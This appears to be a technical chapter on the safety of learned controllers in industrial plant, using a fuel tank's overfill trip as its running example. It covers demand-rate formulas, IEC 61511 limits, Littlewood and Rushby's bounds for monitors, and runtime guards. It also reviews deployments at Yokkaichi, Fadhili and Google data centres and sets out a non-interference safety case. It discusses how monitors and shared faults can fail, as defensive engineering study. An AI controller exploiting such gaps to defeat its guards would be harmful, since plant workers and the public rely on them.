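The restriction in the tank's feed pipe limits how fast any controller can fill the tank, but not how often the level reaches 4.5 m. The tank depends on the trip each time that happens, so engineers estimate both the number of these demands and the chance that the trip fails. A learned controller makes the number of demands much harder to estimate.

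### The frequency formula

The basic formula is

accident frequency = demand rate × probability of failure on demand.

Suppose the tank has one demand in ten years under a PID controller, and its trip fails on 0.5% of demands. Then

0.1 a year × 0.005 = 0.0005 a year,

or five accidents in 10,000 years. An owner with 1,000 such tanks should expect an overflow about every two years.

If the trip developed a hidden fault once in 100 years on average, and technicians tested it once a year and repaired any fault they found, the probability that it was out of order at a random moment would be 0.005. A fault can arise at any point between two tests, so it lasts six months on average, which gives 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Testing twice a year would halve the probability.

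This is right only if the tests find every fault. If one fault in ten escapes every test, perhaps because technicians inject a current instead of lifting the trip's float, those faults accumulate for as long as the trip is in service. Over a 20-year life, they raise the average probability of failure to about 0.0145, nearly three times the original figure.

The formula also assumes that demands are rare compared with tests, that whatever causes a demand does not affect the trip, and that every demand falls within the design basis. A learned controller can violate each of these assumptions.

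### More than one demand a year

If a learned controller causes two demands a year, the formula gives 2 × 0.005 = 0.01 accidents a year, 20 times as many as before. But this is no longer low-demand operation, and the formula overstates the risk. If the trip has failed, the tank overflows at the next demand and someone then repairs the trip, but the formula counts any later demand before the next test as another overflow.

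It is more accurate to start from the trip's faults. The trip develops 0.01 faults a year, and a fault leads to an accident only if a demand arrives before the next test. If demands arrive at random at a rate *d*, and the tests are a time *T* apart, the share of faults that lead to an accident is

1 − (1 − e^(−*dT*)) ÷ (*dT*).

With yearly tests, the two methods compare as follows:

| Demands a year | Accidents a year, simple formula | Accidents a year, counting faults |
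|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.0037 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.0057 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.0090 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.0099 |

When demands are frequent, a fault in the trip is almost always followed by a demand before the next test, so the accident frequency levels off at the trip's fault rate of 0.01 a year. At two demands a year, the tank has about 12 times as many accidents as it did under the PID controller, rather than the 20 times it would have if accidents rose in proportion to demands.

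The process industry's standard uses the same ceiling. In the first edition of IEC 61511, IEC (2003) notes that when demands come more than once a year, the accident rate cannot exceed the trip's rate of dangerous failures. Engineers should then normally use the criteria for continuous operation, which define the safety integrity levels by dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 covers 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ and SIL 2 covers 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. The tank's trip develops 0.01 faults a year, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour. The unaltered trip, which counted as SIL 2 under the PID controller, therefore counts only as SIL 1 under the learned one.

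These criteria do not allow an engineer to use the test interval to justify a higher level. At two demands a year, monthly tests would still reduce the accident frequency from 0.0057 to about 0.0008 a year. However, technicians could leave the trip disabled after any of the 12 tests each year, as could happen at Buncefield.

The ceiling is useful because it does not depend on the controller. If the pipework keeps every rise within the design basis, even a controller that acted at random would make the tank overflow no more than once in 100 years on average. If the owner could accept that frequency, nobody would need to estimate the learned controller's demand rate. That is probably too often for a tank of petrol, so the trip would have to be more reliable.

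But the ceiling covers only faults that develop with time, and trips also wear the valve. If the valve had a 1 in 1,000 chance of jamming on each demand, 100 demands a year would add 0.1 accidents a year, ten times the ceiling.

### Faults that cause a demand and disable the trip

Suppose that one demand in 100 comes from a fault that also disables the trip, such as sediment in a pipe that both level transmitters share. The trip is certain to fail on that demand, and it fails on 0.5% of the others. Its effective probability of failure is

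0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.005 ≈ 0.015,

three times the original figure, and the accident frequency rises from 5 to 15 in 10,000 years. A trip ten times as reliable would reduce the 0.015 only to about 0.0105. Giving each transmitter its own connection to the tank would bring it back to 0.005.

Demands outside the design basis, such as both feeds opening fully with the outlet shut, have the same effect. If nothing restricted the combined feed and one demand in 100 were of this kind, the effective probability of failure would again be about 0.015.

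Expressing shared faults as a fraction of demands can be misleading when the controller changes. One demand in 100, at 0.1 demands a year, is one shared fault in 1,000 years. If a learned controller raises the total to 0.5 demands a year without affecting the shared faults, they become one demand in 500. The accident frequency rises from 0.0015 to 0.0035 a year, even though the effective probability of failure falls to 0.007. Engineers should therefore estimate shared faults as a separate yearly rate.

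Engineers may also find faults shared by the control and protection systems late. IEC points out that the protection system's design is usually unfinished at the first hazard analysis, so engineers have to return to the question once the design exists. The standard requires shared failures to be rare enough compared with the reliability required of the protection system. For the tank, a shared fault that caused one demand in 2,000 would raise the trip's probability of failure by a tenth, which seems a reasonable target.

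### Counting demands in operation

An owner could run the learned controller and count the demands on the protection system. If demands arrive at random at a rate of 0.1 a year, the chance of seeing none in *t* years is e^(−0.1*t*), which falls to 5% after 30 years. So 30 plant-years without a demand would give 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1 a year. The owner needs 47 plant-years if one demand occurs and 63 if two occur.

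Ten similar tanks could supply 30 plant-years of operation in three calendar years if they all ran the same version of the controller under the conditions expected later. A record from tanks whose customers never cancelled a withdrawal would be weak evidence about a tank whose customers often do.

After a learned controller is retrained, its earlier operating record may no longer be good evidence of how often it will call on the protection system. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn that evidence of past performance can quickly become obsolete when an AI system changes its behaviour in response to new data. The 2016 edition of IEC 61511 has a comparable rule for protection equipment selected because of its service record. *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2* (Derbyshire, 2016) says the owner must identify each such device by its revision number and, after any change, justify why the old record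 still applies. The same reasoning applies to learned controllers, although the rule does not cover them. If ten tanks use the same controller and the owner retrains it every month, each version accumulates only 0.83 plant-years of operation. Even if there were no demands in that time, the owner could be 95% confident only that the demand rate was below 3.6 a year per tank.

After retraining the controller, the owner has to restart the count only for demands that the controller's commands cause. The record of demands from pump failures and jammed valves still applies, provided that the new version does not work the equipment harder, because those faults do not depend on the controller's program. A retrained version may well be safer than the last one. Adelard notes that further training on operating data may make failures on unfamiliar inputs less likely. But the owner has no established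 way to decide how much of the old version's record to transfer to the new one.

A simulator that runs 1,000 times as fast as the plant covers 30 years in 11 days, so an owner could test every version. Such tests support a statistical claim only if each situation occurs as often in the tests as in real operation, and if the tester can reliably tell success from failure. For the tank, the second condition is easy to meet, because the tester only has to check whether the level reached 4.5 m. Matching the frequencies is harder. If customers cancel a withdrawal every month but the simulator includes one cancellation a year, the test will underestimate the resulting demands by a factor of 12.

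### Limits on what an owner may claim

IEC 61511 limits how low a demand rate an owner can claim, however good the plant's record. If the control system does not itself meet the standard, the owner must assume that its dangerous failures place demands on the protection system at least 10⁻⁵ times an hour, which is 0.088 times a year, or about once in 11 years. An owner with 300 plant-years without a demand could be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.01 a year, but would still have to use 0.088 in the calculation.

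The limit is the lower edge of SIL 1 for continuous operation, so claiming a better rate amounts to claiming that the control system is safety equipment. The consultancy Kenexis considers the sentence that sets the limit probably the most argued-over in the standard, and it treats the limit as still in force after the 2016 revision.

The limit caps how reliable an owner may assume a learned controller to be, but the owner still needs evidence to assume a failure rate as low as 10⁻⁵ an hour. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC noted in September 2024 that no method existed to quantify an AI component's failure probability. In their view, this makes it difficult to trust such a component to perform a function "with any level of integrity".

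Adelard still treats the problem as open in its *Route Map* of March 2026, written for the British regulator. It leaves the frequency of failures out of its table of risks because that frequency may be hard to determine for AI algorithms. Adelard considers it especially hard to estimate how often an algorithm will fail on inputs unlike its training data.

Counting demands can still put an upper bound on how often one fixed version has caused them under known conditions, even if nobody can explain the rate. The regulators found no way to work out the probability for the component itself, which an owner needs before a new version has run. For a new version, it is safer to assume a pessimistic demand rate or to rely on the upper limit set by the trip's own fault rate.

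### A complex channel and a possibly perfect one

Adding a second trip does not let an engineer simply multiply the two failure probabilities, even if the trips share no equipment, because some demands are harder to handle than others. Suppose that one demand in ten is hard, that each of two trips fails on 5% of hard demands, and that neither fails on an easy one. Each trip then fails on 0.005 of all demands. Multiplying gives 0.000025, but both actually fail on

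0.1 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00025

of demands, ten times as many. To correct the product, an engineer would have to know how difficulty varies across demands for both designs, and engineers rarely do.

In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem when one of the two channels is very simple. Littlewood had met it in the early 1990s during the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The station's main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it contained no faults, so its target was to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, and either system alone could shut down the reactor.

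For a channel as simple as the backup, an engineer might plausibly claim that the design contains no dangerous faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect". Let *p*A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand, and *p*B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. The argument then runs as follows:

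1. If A works or B is perfect, the plant is safe. The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. Whether B is perfect is a fixed fact about its design. Once *p*A is known, learning that B is imperfect does not change the chance that A fails on this particular demand.
4. The probability that the whole system fails is therefore at most *p*A × *p*B.

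Hard demands no longer spoil the multiplication, because perfection covers all demands at once.

In practice, nobody knows *p*A and *p*B exactly, and an assessor's beliefs about them may be linked. If A fails in a test because someone misunderstood the requirements, the assessor will also trust B less. Littlewood and Rushby handle this by adding a term *C*, the probability of a fault common to both channels, which they set high enough to cover the linked doubts as well. The bound becomes approximately

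*C* + *P*A × *P*B,

where the capital letters are the assessor's estimates. With 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *P*A and 10⁻² for *P*B, the result is 2 × 10⁻⁵. Half of it comes from *C*. If both channels were good enough to bring the product down to 10⁻⁸, the total would still be 10⁻⁵.

Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo developed an alternative method that does not assume the beliefs are independent. Its rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that *p*A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that *p*B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect".

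The result applies only to design faults. Littlewood and Rushby leave out hardware failures, such as a stuck solenoid or a jammed valve, though they say these would be easy to add. Hardware is probably the larger source of failure for the tank's trip, which compares one reading with one number.

The estimate of *P*B is also a judgement. A mathematical proof that the program matches its specification supports the estimate, but the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible, but acknowledge that nobody had experience assessing such probabilities. The later paper *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* considers how the service record of earlier, similar systems could support the estimate.

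The proof allows channel A to be a learned program that decides when to shut the plant down, because A may be as complicated as its designer likes. The proof still requires a value for *P*A. Littlewood and Rushby think that random testing can support values down to about 10⁻⁴. Supporting 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 simulated demands without a failure. Every retrained version would have to pass the tests again, on demands that match real ones. If the assessor does not accept those tests, *P*A has to be 1, the bound becomes *C* + *P*B, and the safety claim relies entirely on the simple channel.

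### Needless trips

A second channel that can stop the plant can also trip it needlessly. Needless trips are no less likely when real demands are rare, because the logic must give the correct output at every check. If the tank's trip checks the level every 100 ms, it performs about 315 million checks a year, while a real demand may occur once in ten years.

Littlewood and Rushby therefore add up the costs of both kinds of failure. Suppose an overflow of the tank would cost £50 million and a needless stoppage £20,000. With one trip channel and 0.0005 overflows a year, overflows cost an average of £25,000 a year. A second channel that made overflows ten times rarer would save £22,500 a year, but if it also caused two needless stoppages a year, those would cost £40,000. So a designer has to estimate needless stoppages before adding a channel, although a net loss alone does not justify leaving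 it out. According to the IEC text, many countries expect owners to keep adding protection until the cost is disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

A protection system can also cause danger by acting when it doesn't need to. In 1997, American Airlines Flight 903 stalled and rolled faster than 40 degrees a second, the limit above which a monitoring system treated readings as implausible. The system responded as if a data connection had failed and reset it, which blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked exactly as specified. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that even a perfect monitor is only as good as the property it checks.

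A second trip is easier to justify for the tank, because a shut feed valve is safe and the rule "level at or above 4.5 m" closely matches the danger. It needs a much stronger justification on a plant where stopping is itself hazardous.

### Credit for a runtime guard

A runtime guard should reduce the two demands a year that the learned controller places on the protection system, but an engineer may subtract only the demands that the guard can be shown to prevent. IEC 61511 limits the risk reduction that can be claimed for a protective function in an ordinary control system. The 2003 edition required it to be below a factor of 10, and Derbyshire reports that the 2016 edition also allows exactly 10. To claim more, the owner has to build the function to the standard for protection systems.

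The 2016 edition also lets the owner claim no more than two such functions as layers within the control system, or only one if the control system itself started the sequence of events. The layers must also be independent. In discussing these clauses, Kenexis warns that a standby processor in the control system does not provide redundancy. For a learned controller, a standby running the same trained program would issue the same bad command.

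Suppose that 1.95 of the tank's two yearly demands come from bad commands and the other 0.05 from a feed valve that jams open. The guard has its own transmitter and logic but closes the same valve. It can therefore take credit for the bad commands and none for the jams:

1.95 ÷ 10 + 0.05 = 0.245 demands a year.

This is low-demand operation again, and the simple formula gives about 0.0012 accidents a year, still more than twice the 0.0005 with the PID controller. Even if the guard never failed, the valve would still cause 0.05 demands a year.

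Littlewood and Rushby provide a way to justify a different figure. They analyse a complex channel that runs continuously while a simple, possibly perfect monitor watches for unsafe behaviour. The rate of failures that get past the monitor is at most

*M* + *F* × *P*,

where *F* is the complex channel's failure rate, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* is the rate of failures in equipment that both rely on. They discuss an Airbus A340 that ran short of fuel in two engines in 2005 to show how much *M* can matter. A separate device measured the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the warning computer ignored it unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. One of those computers wrongly counted as healthy, so the crew got no warning.

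The engineer still has to estimate *F*, the learned controller's failure rate. A guard makes this easier than a trip does because it acts often enough to count. If it intervenes 20 times in its first year, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 29 a year, without waiting 30 years. Treating each intervention as what would otherwise have been a demand on the trip is cautious, since many of those rises would have stopped before 4.5 m. With *F* at 20 a year, *P* at 1% and *M* at 0.05 a year for the jammed valve, the bound is 0.25 demands a year.

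That average combines a 99% chance that the guard's design is sound and the trip receives 0.05 demands a year with a 1% chance that the design is flawed and the trip receives up to 20. An owner with one tank will have one or the other, so the engineer should check that the tank would be tolerably safe with a flawed design, at least until a few months of operation have made a flaw unlikely.

Whether a guard keeps its credit after the controller is retrained depends on what the guard checks. A guard that closes the feed at 4.14 m responds to the level, whatever command raised it, so a new version of the controller does not change its coverage. A guard that recognises only certain kinds of bad command may lose coverage after retraining, as the simulated car's obstacle monitor did. Adelard says more research is needed on how much guards and monitors can reduce risk. Until that is better understood,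 a factor of 10 is a sensible limit for a guard with its own transmitter and logic. A guard that takes its level reading from the learned controller should get no credit, because one wrong reading could both cause the demand and keep the guard from acting.

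## Learned controllers that have run on real plant

Most of the learned controllers described so far ran in simulation or in a laboratory, but a few have operated commercial plant. These include controllers for a distillation column in Japan, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia, Google's data centres, and the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. The developers report energy savings in percent but give almost no figures for how often a guard, an operator or a trip had to act, so their reports are of little help to an owner who needs a demand rate.

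### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber from butadiene, which it purifies in a distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan. The liquid level in the column has to stay steady to keep the product pure, and the plant saves steam by heating the column with as much waste heat as possible. Neither PID control nor a more elaborate method that predicts the plant's response from a model could do both, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave these details in a 2026 conference talk, which Control Global covered in *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, which supplied the controller, sponsored the article.

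Yokogawa, which makes industrial control systems, had developed a reinforcement learning algorithm with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. Its engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller there. According to Yokogawa (2022), they then used past operating data to check what the controller did when problems occurred. They repeated the checks on live data and asked experienced operators whether they were satisfied with its commands. Sakura says that for six months operators read the controller's recommendations and entered the ones they accepted. Neither company gives the share they rejected, which would have been a useful safety figure.

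On 17 January 2022 the controller began operating the two valves directly, and it ran for 35 days without a break. At their old pace, operators would have made about 3,400 adjustments in that time. Sakura reports that nobody took over manually and that all the product met its specification. ENEOS formally adopted the controller in 2023, and Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

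Yokogawa (2023) reports a 40% saving in steam compared with manual control. The baseline, given in a footnote, is the steam previously used to maintain the level, so the figure does not apply to the whole plant. Outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C during the first year, and the controller coped with both summer and winter. Yokogawa also claims that the controller can, to a certain extent, handle situations it has not encountered before. The first year of operation supports this claim for changes in weather but provides little evidence about rare equipment faults.

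Fixed rules limited the controller's commands, and the plant's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems stayed active. Sakura's principle was that the learned program was "never the only safety barrier". Yokogawa explains that the plant's main control system includes interlocks and works alongside separate emergency shutdown equipment. The interlocks therefore share a platform with ordinary control and are less independent than the shutdown equipment. The companies do not say in their written accounts whether the shutdown equipment has its own level sensor and valves.

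Operators could also switch the controller off. Nobody took over during the 35 days, but in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an interview with the plant's staff, one staff member recalls several phone calls from operators asking whether they could switch it off. The controller was moving the valves in ways the operators had not thought of.

Asking permission before switching off a learned controller also delays the operator. If the tank level were rising at the fastest rate in the design basis, it would rise 1.2 m during a two-minute phone call, more than the distance from the 3.5 m target to the trip setpoint. Operators need standing permission to switch the controller off, and managers should not treat an unnecessary switch-off as a mistake.

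It is unclear how much of the four-year record belongs to one version of the controller. Yokogawa reported in 2023 that the same model remained usable after modifications during a routine shutdown. But in the staff interview, Yokogawa says a new version with better stability started in April 2022, after a scheduled shutdown that followed the 35-day test. Yokogawa therefore seems to have used different versions for the test and the year that followed. The staff were also building another model, which they hoped would hold the level within about 2% of its target instead of 5%.

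Even if a single version had run for four years without a demand on the protection system, an owner could be 95% confident only that the rate of demands was below about 0.75 a year. The absence of "model-related problems" is weaker evidence, because the protection system may still have acted for other reasons.

### Several controllers on one gas plant

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several learned controllers were running part of Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They control acid gas removal, in which an amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then cleans the solution for reuse. Engineers trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. They connected the controllers to the plant's control system to use its existing safety functions.

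In initial results, amine and steam use fell by 10% to 15%, electricity use fell by about 5%, and operators intervened manually much less. A detailed evaluation was still under way. Yokogawa did not say how many controllers there were, how long they had run or how often a safeguard had acted, so the announcement is good evidence that the installation exists but not that it is safe.

Using several learned controllers adds a hazard that a single one does not have, because commands that are acceptable individually may be dangerous in combination, as with the tank's two feeds. If an operator switches one controller off, the others also have to work with a conventional controller or a person in its place, which their training may not have included. Yokogawa describes the Fadhili controllers as coordinated, but does not explain what happens when one of them stops. An owner planning a similar installation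 should test every combination of controllers that operators can switch off, which for four controllers means only 16 combinations.

Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan described the training in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025). Engineers set boundaries, and the program receives a penalty as it moves away from the desired result. He calls the boundaries guardrails, but a penalty in training only makes a bad command less likely. Unlike the separate rules at Yokkaichi, it cannot block a bad command during operation.

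Gopalakrishnan expects a typical project to take one to two years. He says Yokogawa develops the models away from the plant, then installs a small program that exchanges data with the plant's control system, because he would not be comfortable opening the control system fully to a cloud application. He also mentions a trial at a Japanese brewery that shortened fermentation from 336 hours to 240, but gives no details of its safeguards.

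### Google's data centres

In 2016 Google began using a learned system to recommend settings for data-centre cooling, but operators found that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort. By 2018 a learned controller was applying the settings directly through commands sent from the cloud, as Gamble and Gao describe in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018).

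Every five minutes, the controller receives readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the controller chooses the combination that should use the least energy within a set of safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the settings against a second set of limits before applying them.

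*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, which would require a public first-hand source showing that it is more than predictive control. The distinction matters little for non-interference, because the networks learned their predictions from data either way.

Gamble and Gao list eight safety mechanisms, not all of which are independent. Human override, conventional rules held in reserve and a smooth transfer between controllers are all parts of one handover. The two checks on each command are more independent, because one runs in the cloud and the other at the data centre. If a fault in the cloud software disabled the cloud check, the on-site check could still reject a bad command. However, the on-site control system apparently also holds the conventional rules, so a fault there could disable both the on-site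 check and the fallback.

The controller was also designed to hand over automatically if it broke a safety limit. Gamble and Gao do not say how often this happened or how often operators took over. They report that the energy needed per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later.

Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in return for safety, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. The record from the narrow range would then be weak evidence of safety, because the controller would be operating in conditions new to it.

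### Two cooling plants and a controller retrained every day

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of a later project by Google, its AI laboratory DeepMind, and Trane, a supplier of building control systems. The learned controller ran the chillers, pumps and cooling towers for several buildings on a university campus and for a commercial building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes it sent up to 12 commands, which either set targets for equipment or switched it on or off.

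The researchers switched daily between the learned controller and Trane's conventional one for three months at each site. They discarded data from the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling load. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the commercial building. This is stronger evidence of savings than a comparison with past years, because both controllers ran in the same season on the same equipment, and Trane had tuned the conventional one beforehand.

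The daily alternation also tested the fallback. A conventional controller that takes over only in an emergency can have a hidden fault for years, like an idle trip. Here the conventional controller took over roughly 45 times at each site, so a fault in the handover would probably have appeared within days.

The controller's program guaranteed that every command satisfied 59 limits, and the building's control system could alter any command that failed the system's own safety checks. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, such as temperatures and flow rates. The controller could only predict whether a command would break one of these. Luo and colleagues report that it stayed within them most of the time, at a rate comparable to the conventional controller's.

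The researchers found that some of the limits were wrong. Building managers could recognise an unacceptable situation, but had never had to write down every rule in advance. Some rules conflicted, so at times no command was permitted. Others prohibited actions the conventional controller took routinely, and the researchers worked with Trane to relax those rules.

It is reasonable for an owner to relax a comfort or efficiency limit that a controller keeps reaching, but relaxing a trip setpoint for the same reason would remove safety margin. The owner should therefore list trip setpoints separately from those other limits and require a new safety analysis before anyone changes them.

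The first networks were useless for choosing commands because the conventional controller had rarely varied its own, so the historical data contained little information about their effects. The networks predicted energy use with a low average error from the other readings, but made almost no use of the commands. The researchers discovered this by changing one command at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected. One remedy was to train only on data from the learned controller's own operation, even though the researchers had about ten times as much data from the conventional one.

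To learn from its own operation, the controller had to experiment on working equipment. It first discarded any command that it predicted would break a limit. From the rest, it sometimes chose one partly because its networks disagreed about the result. This is acceptable where the worst likely outcome is a warm building, but few owners would allow it on a petrol storage tank.

Luo and colleagues also mention that the controller was sometimes "kicked out", or removed from control, though their main text doesn't say how many times this happened or how many of the removals were necessary. Watching for removals helped them find faulty data that their automatic checks had missed. The project's data problems included missing readings, sudden jumps, physically impossible values and sensors stuck at one value, as at Buncefield. The removals are still the clearest case in the four accounts of a safeguard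 that had to act.

The researchers retrained the controller every day. If they put each new version into service, no version controlled either site for more than about a day. The results are then evidence about the training method and its safeguards, but weak evidence about any particular version.

### Comparing the safeguards

| | Yokkaichi column | Fadhili gas plant | Google data centres | Two cooling plants |
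|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller commands | Two valves | Acid gas removal | Cooling equipment | Up to 12 targets and on-off commands |
| Guard | Fixed rules on commands | Not stated | Checks in the cloud and on site | 59 command limits, plus checks by the building's control system |
| Conventional equipment kept | Alarms, interlocks, emergency shutdown | Existing safety functions | On-site control system | Building control system |
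| Fallback | Operators | Not stated | Conventional rules | Conventional controller |
| Time in control | 35 days, then over four years | Not stated | About nine months by mid-2018 | Alternate days for three months at each site |
| Safeguard actions reported | No manual takeover in the first 35 days | None stated | No count | Some removals from control, not counted |
| Measured result | 40% less steam for level control | 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less electricity | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling | 9% and 13% less energy |

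Yokkaichi relies most on restricting what the learned controller can do. The controller commands only two valves, so engineers can study the worst effects those valves could have, separately or together, much as they can for the tank's two feeds. ENEOS chose a task that its existing controllers could not do and kept PID control wherever it already worked well. This limited the number of learned commands, but it also affected the choice of fallback.

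Staff at Yokkaichi say they can simply return to normal operation if something goes wrong. Normal operation used to mean an operator adjusting these two valves every 15 minutes. The fallback therefore depends on a skill that operators have had little reason to practise for more than four years. Bye asks whether people will still be able to intervene after a long period of only monitoring a system, and whether staff who have only ever monitored will learn to intervene. Newer operators at Yokkaichi may never have run the column by hand. ENEOS could schedule one day of manual operation a month, which would give up about 3% of the steam saving.

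The cooling projects gave their controllers wider authority and relied more on guards, with conventional rules ready to take over automatically. This is possible because conventional control already worked there, and the learned controller only improved efficiency. Operators need no special skill for the fallback, although someone still has to notice faults that the automatic checks miss. The tank's PID fallback has the same advantage.

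Both Google and ENEOS had people review a learned program's recommendations before giving it direct control. This stage can expose bad commands before they do harm, but it does not fully test direct control, because an operator who enters each setting by hand filters out bad ones and slows the controller down. Once the controller acts directly, the guard has to do that filtering.

### Slow plants and missing counts

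All of these processes appear to change slowly enough for people to watch them. Google's controllers sent commands every five minutes, and operators at Yokkaichi had managed with an adjustment every 15 minutes. On the tank, a net inflow of 0.10 m³/s would raise the level by 3 m between two commands sent five minutes apart, so the tank's guard checks the level every second. A learned controller's good record on a cooling plant is therefore weak evidence that it would work safely on a process that can become dangerous within a minute.

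The consequences of failure also differ. If a building's cooling fails, people are uncomfortable and equipment may overheat. Yokkaichi and Fadhili handle flammable materials, so they are closer to the plants where protection systems matter most, but their published accounts give the least detail about safeguards. Bye mentions a learned level controller in the chemical industry that is the closest match to the tank, but he does not name the plant or say how long the controller has run.

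The nuclear industry has long used machine learning, mostly for tasks other than control. The IAEA's *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry* (2025) lists condition monitoring, fault diagnosis and maintenance planning as the classic uses in operating reactors. These programs inform staff but do not move equipment, so their record cannot be used to estimate how often a learned controller would place a demand on the protection system.

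The developers or their customers supplied all the results in the table. The energy savings may still be real, and Luo and colleagues are unusually open about what went wrong. But a company has little reason to announce a trial that it stopped after repeated trips, so the published cases probably look better than a random selection of trials would. None of the four accounts describes a safeguard that failed when needed, which is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because there are so few installations and so little information about how often their safeguards acted.

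Plant owners could collect the missing figures at little cost. For the tank, they would need to log the hours each version of the controller ran, every time the guard closed the feed, every switch to the PID controller and its cause, and every trip. They should also log each occasion when an operator wanted to switch the controller off but did not, because a count of takeovers would not include the calls at Yokkaichi.

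## The safety case and what regulators ask for

Logs of guard actions and trips are useful to a regulator as part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the tank, the stated use covers one version of the learned controller, the restriction in the feed pipe and a net inflow of up to 0.10 m³/s. A change to any of these can invalidate the argument.

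### A safety case for the tank

The top claim is that nothing the learned controller does can stop the trip from keeping the level below the 5.0 m rim. The four claims of non-interference support it. For each claim, the engineer records the evidence and the finding that would defeat it, so a reviewer knows what to look for.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| **Top claim:** the controller cannot stop the trip from doing its job | The four claims below, and a hazard analysis that found no other route | A route that none of the four claims covers |
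| 1. The trip's command takes priority | Wiring drawings, and a trip test with the controller's output held at "open" | The valve stays open, or reopens without a reset |
| 2. The controller cannot disable or slow the trip | A trace of every cable into the trip's cabinet, failed attempts to change the setpoint from the controller's computer, and timed valve closures | An unrecorded connection, or a closing time above 20 s |
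| 3. The controller cannot push the tank outside the design basis | The measured size of the pipe restriction, the worst-case calculation and the log of trips | A net inflow above 0.10 m³/s, or more demands than the safety case assumes |
| 4. The controller does not mislead staff | The trip's own display, calibration records, and exercises in which the controller's screen is wrong | Someone bypasses or adjusts the trip because of what the controller's screen shows |

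The findings that would defeat a claim should be exact enough for a technician to check. Suppose a hole 120 mm wide passes 0.10 m³/s at the highest supply pressure. A plate with a hole of that size would violate the third claim as soon as the hole began to wear. The engineer could instead fit a plate with a 116 mm hole, which passes about 0.093 m³/s, and have the plate replaced before the hole reaches 120 mm.

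The fourth claim has the weakest evidence. Even if 20 operators took part in an exercise and none believed the false screen, the owner could be 95% confident only that fewer than 14% of operators would be misled. Operators also know when they are in an exercise, and the danger is greatest in real operation, after the controller has been right for a year and they have come to trust it.

### Where a complete-looking argument fails

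A safety case can have a document in every box of the table and still be wrong, most often because somebody assumed independence without testing it. Suppose the claim is that the controller's level transmitter and the trip's transmitter fail independently, and the evidence is a parts list showing that they come from different manufacturers. One technician then calibrates both against the same reference gauge, which reads 0.3 m too low. The worst-case peak is now 5.1 m, as in the earlier miscalibration example, and the alarm that compares the two readings stays silent because they agree.

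An operating record is too short to rule out faults of this kind. The target suggested earlier was a shared fault in no more than one demand in 2,000, or one in 20,000 years if a demand occurs every ten years. The engineer has to look for shared causes directly, by asking who maintains each instrument, with what tools and on which day, and by creating faults on purpose. The technician can cut the power to the controller's cabinet, freeze its transmitter and flood its network with data, repeating the trip test each time.

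Claims can also share evidence without anyone noticing. The closing time of 20 s supports the second claim directly and is also used in the worst-case calculation for the third. If the valve takes 40 s, both claims fail. An engineer can find such weak points by listing every number in the safety case and marking each claim that uses it.

A similar table for Tank 912 at Buncefield could have listed a gauge, a separate switch and regular tests of the switch. A reviewer who asked what would defeat the claim might have found that a test could leave the switch disabled. Checking only that the tests had taken place would not have revealed this.

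### Three ways to justify an AI component

The two studies from March 2026 for Britain's nuclear regulator offer a way to organise the argument. Adelard expects any justification to be mainly about the wider system, since current methods cannot bring an AI component to the reliability of conventional software. It gives three claims that an owner could make:

1. The system can tolerate any failure of the AI.
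2. The AI could cause a hazard, but other equipment or people prevent it.
3. The AI could cause a hazard, but using it prevents or reduces greater risks.

An owner may use different claims for different hazards. For the tank, the first claim covers a rise that is too fast, because the pipe restriction prevents any command from producing one. A slow overfill needs the second claim, with the guard and the trip as the other equipment. The third claim would suit a robot that keeps workers away from radiation, but an owner could hardly make it for a controller meant to save energy.

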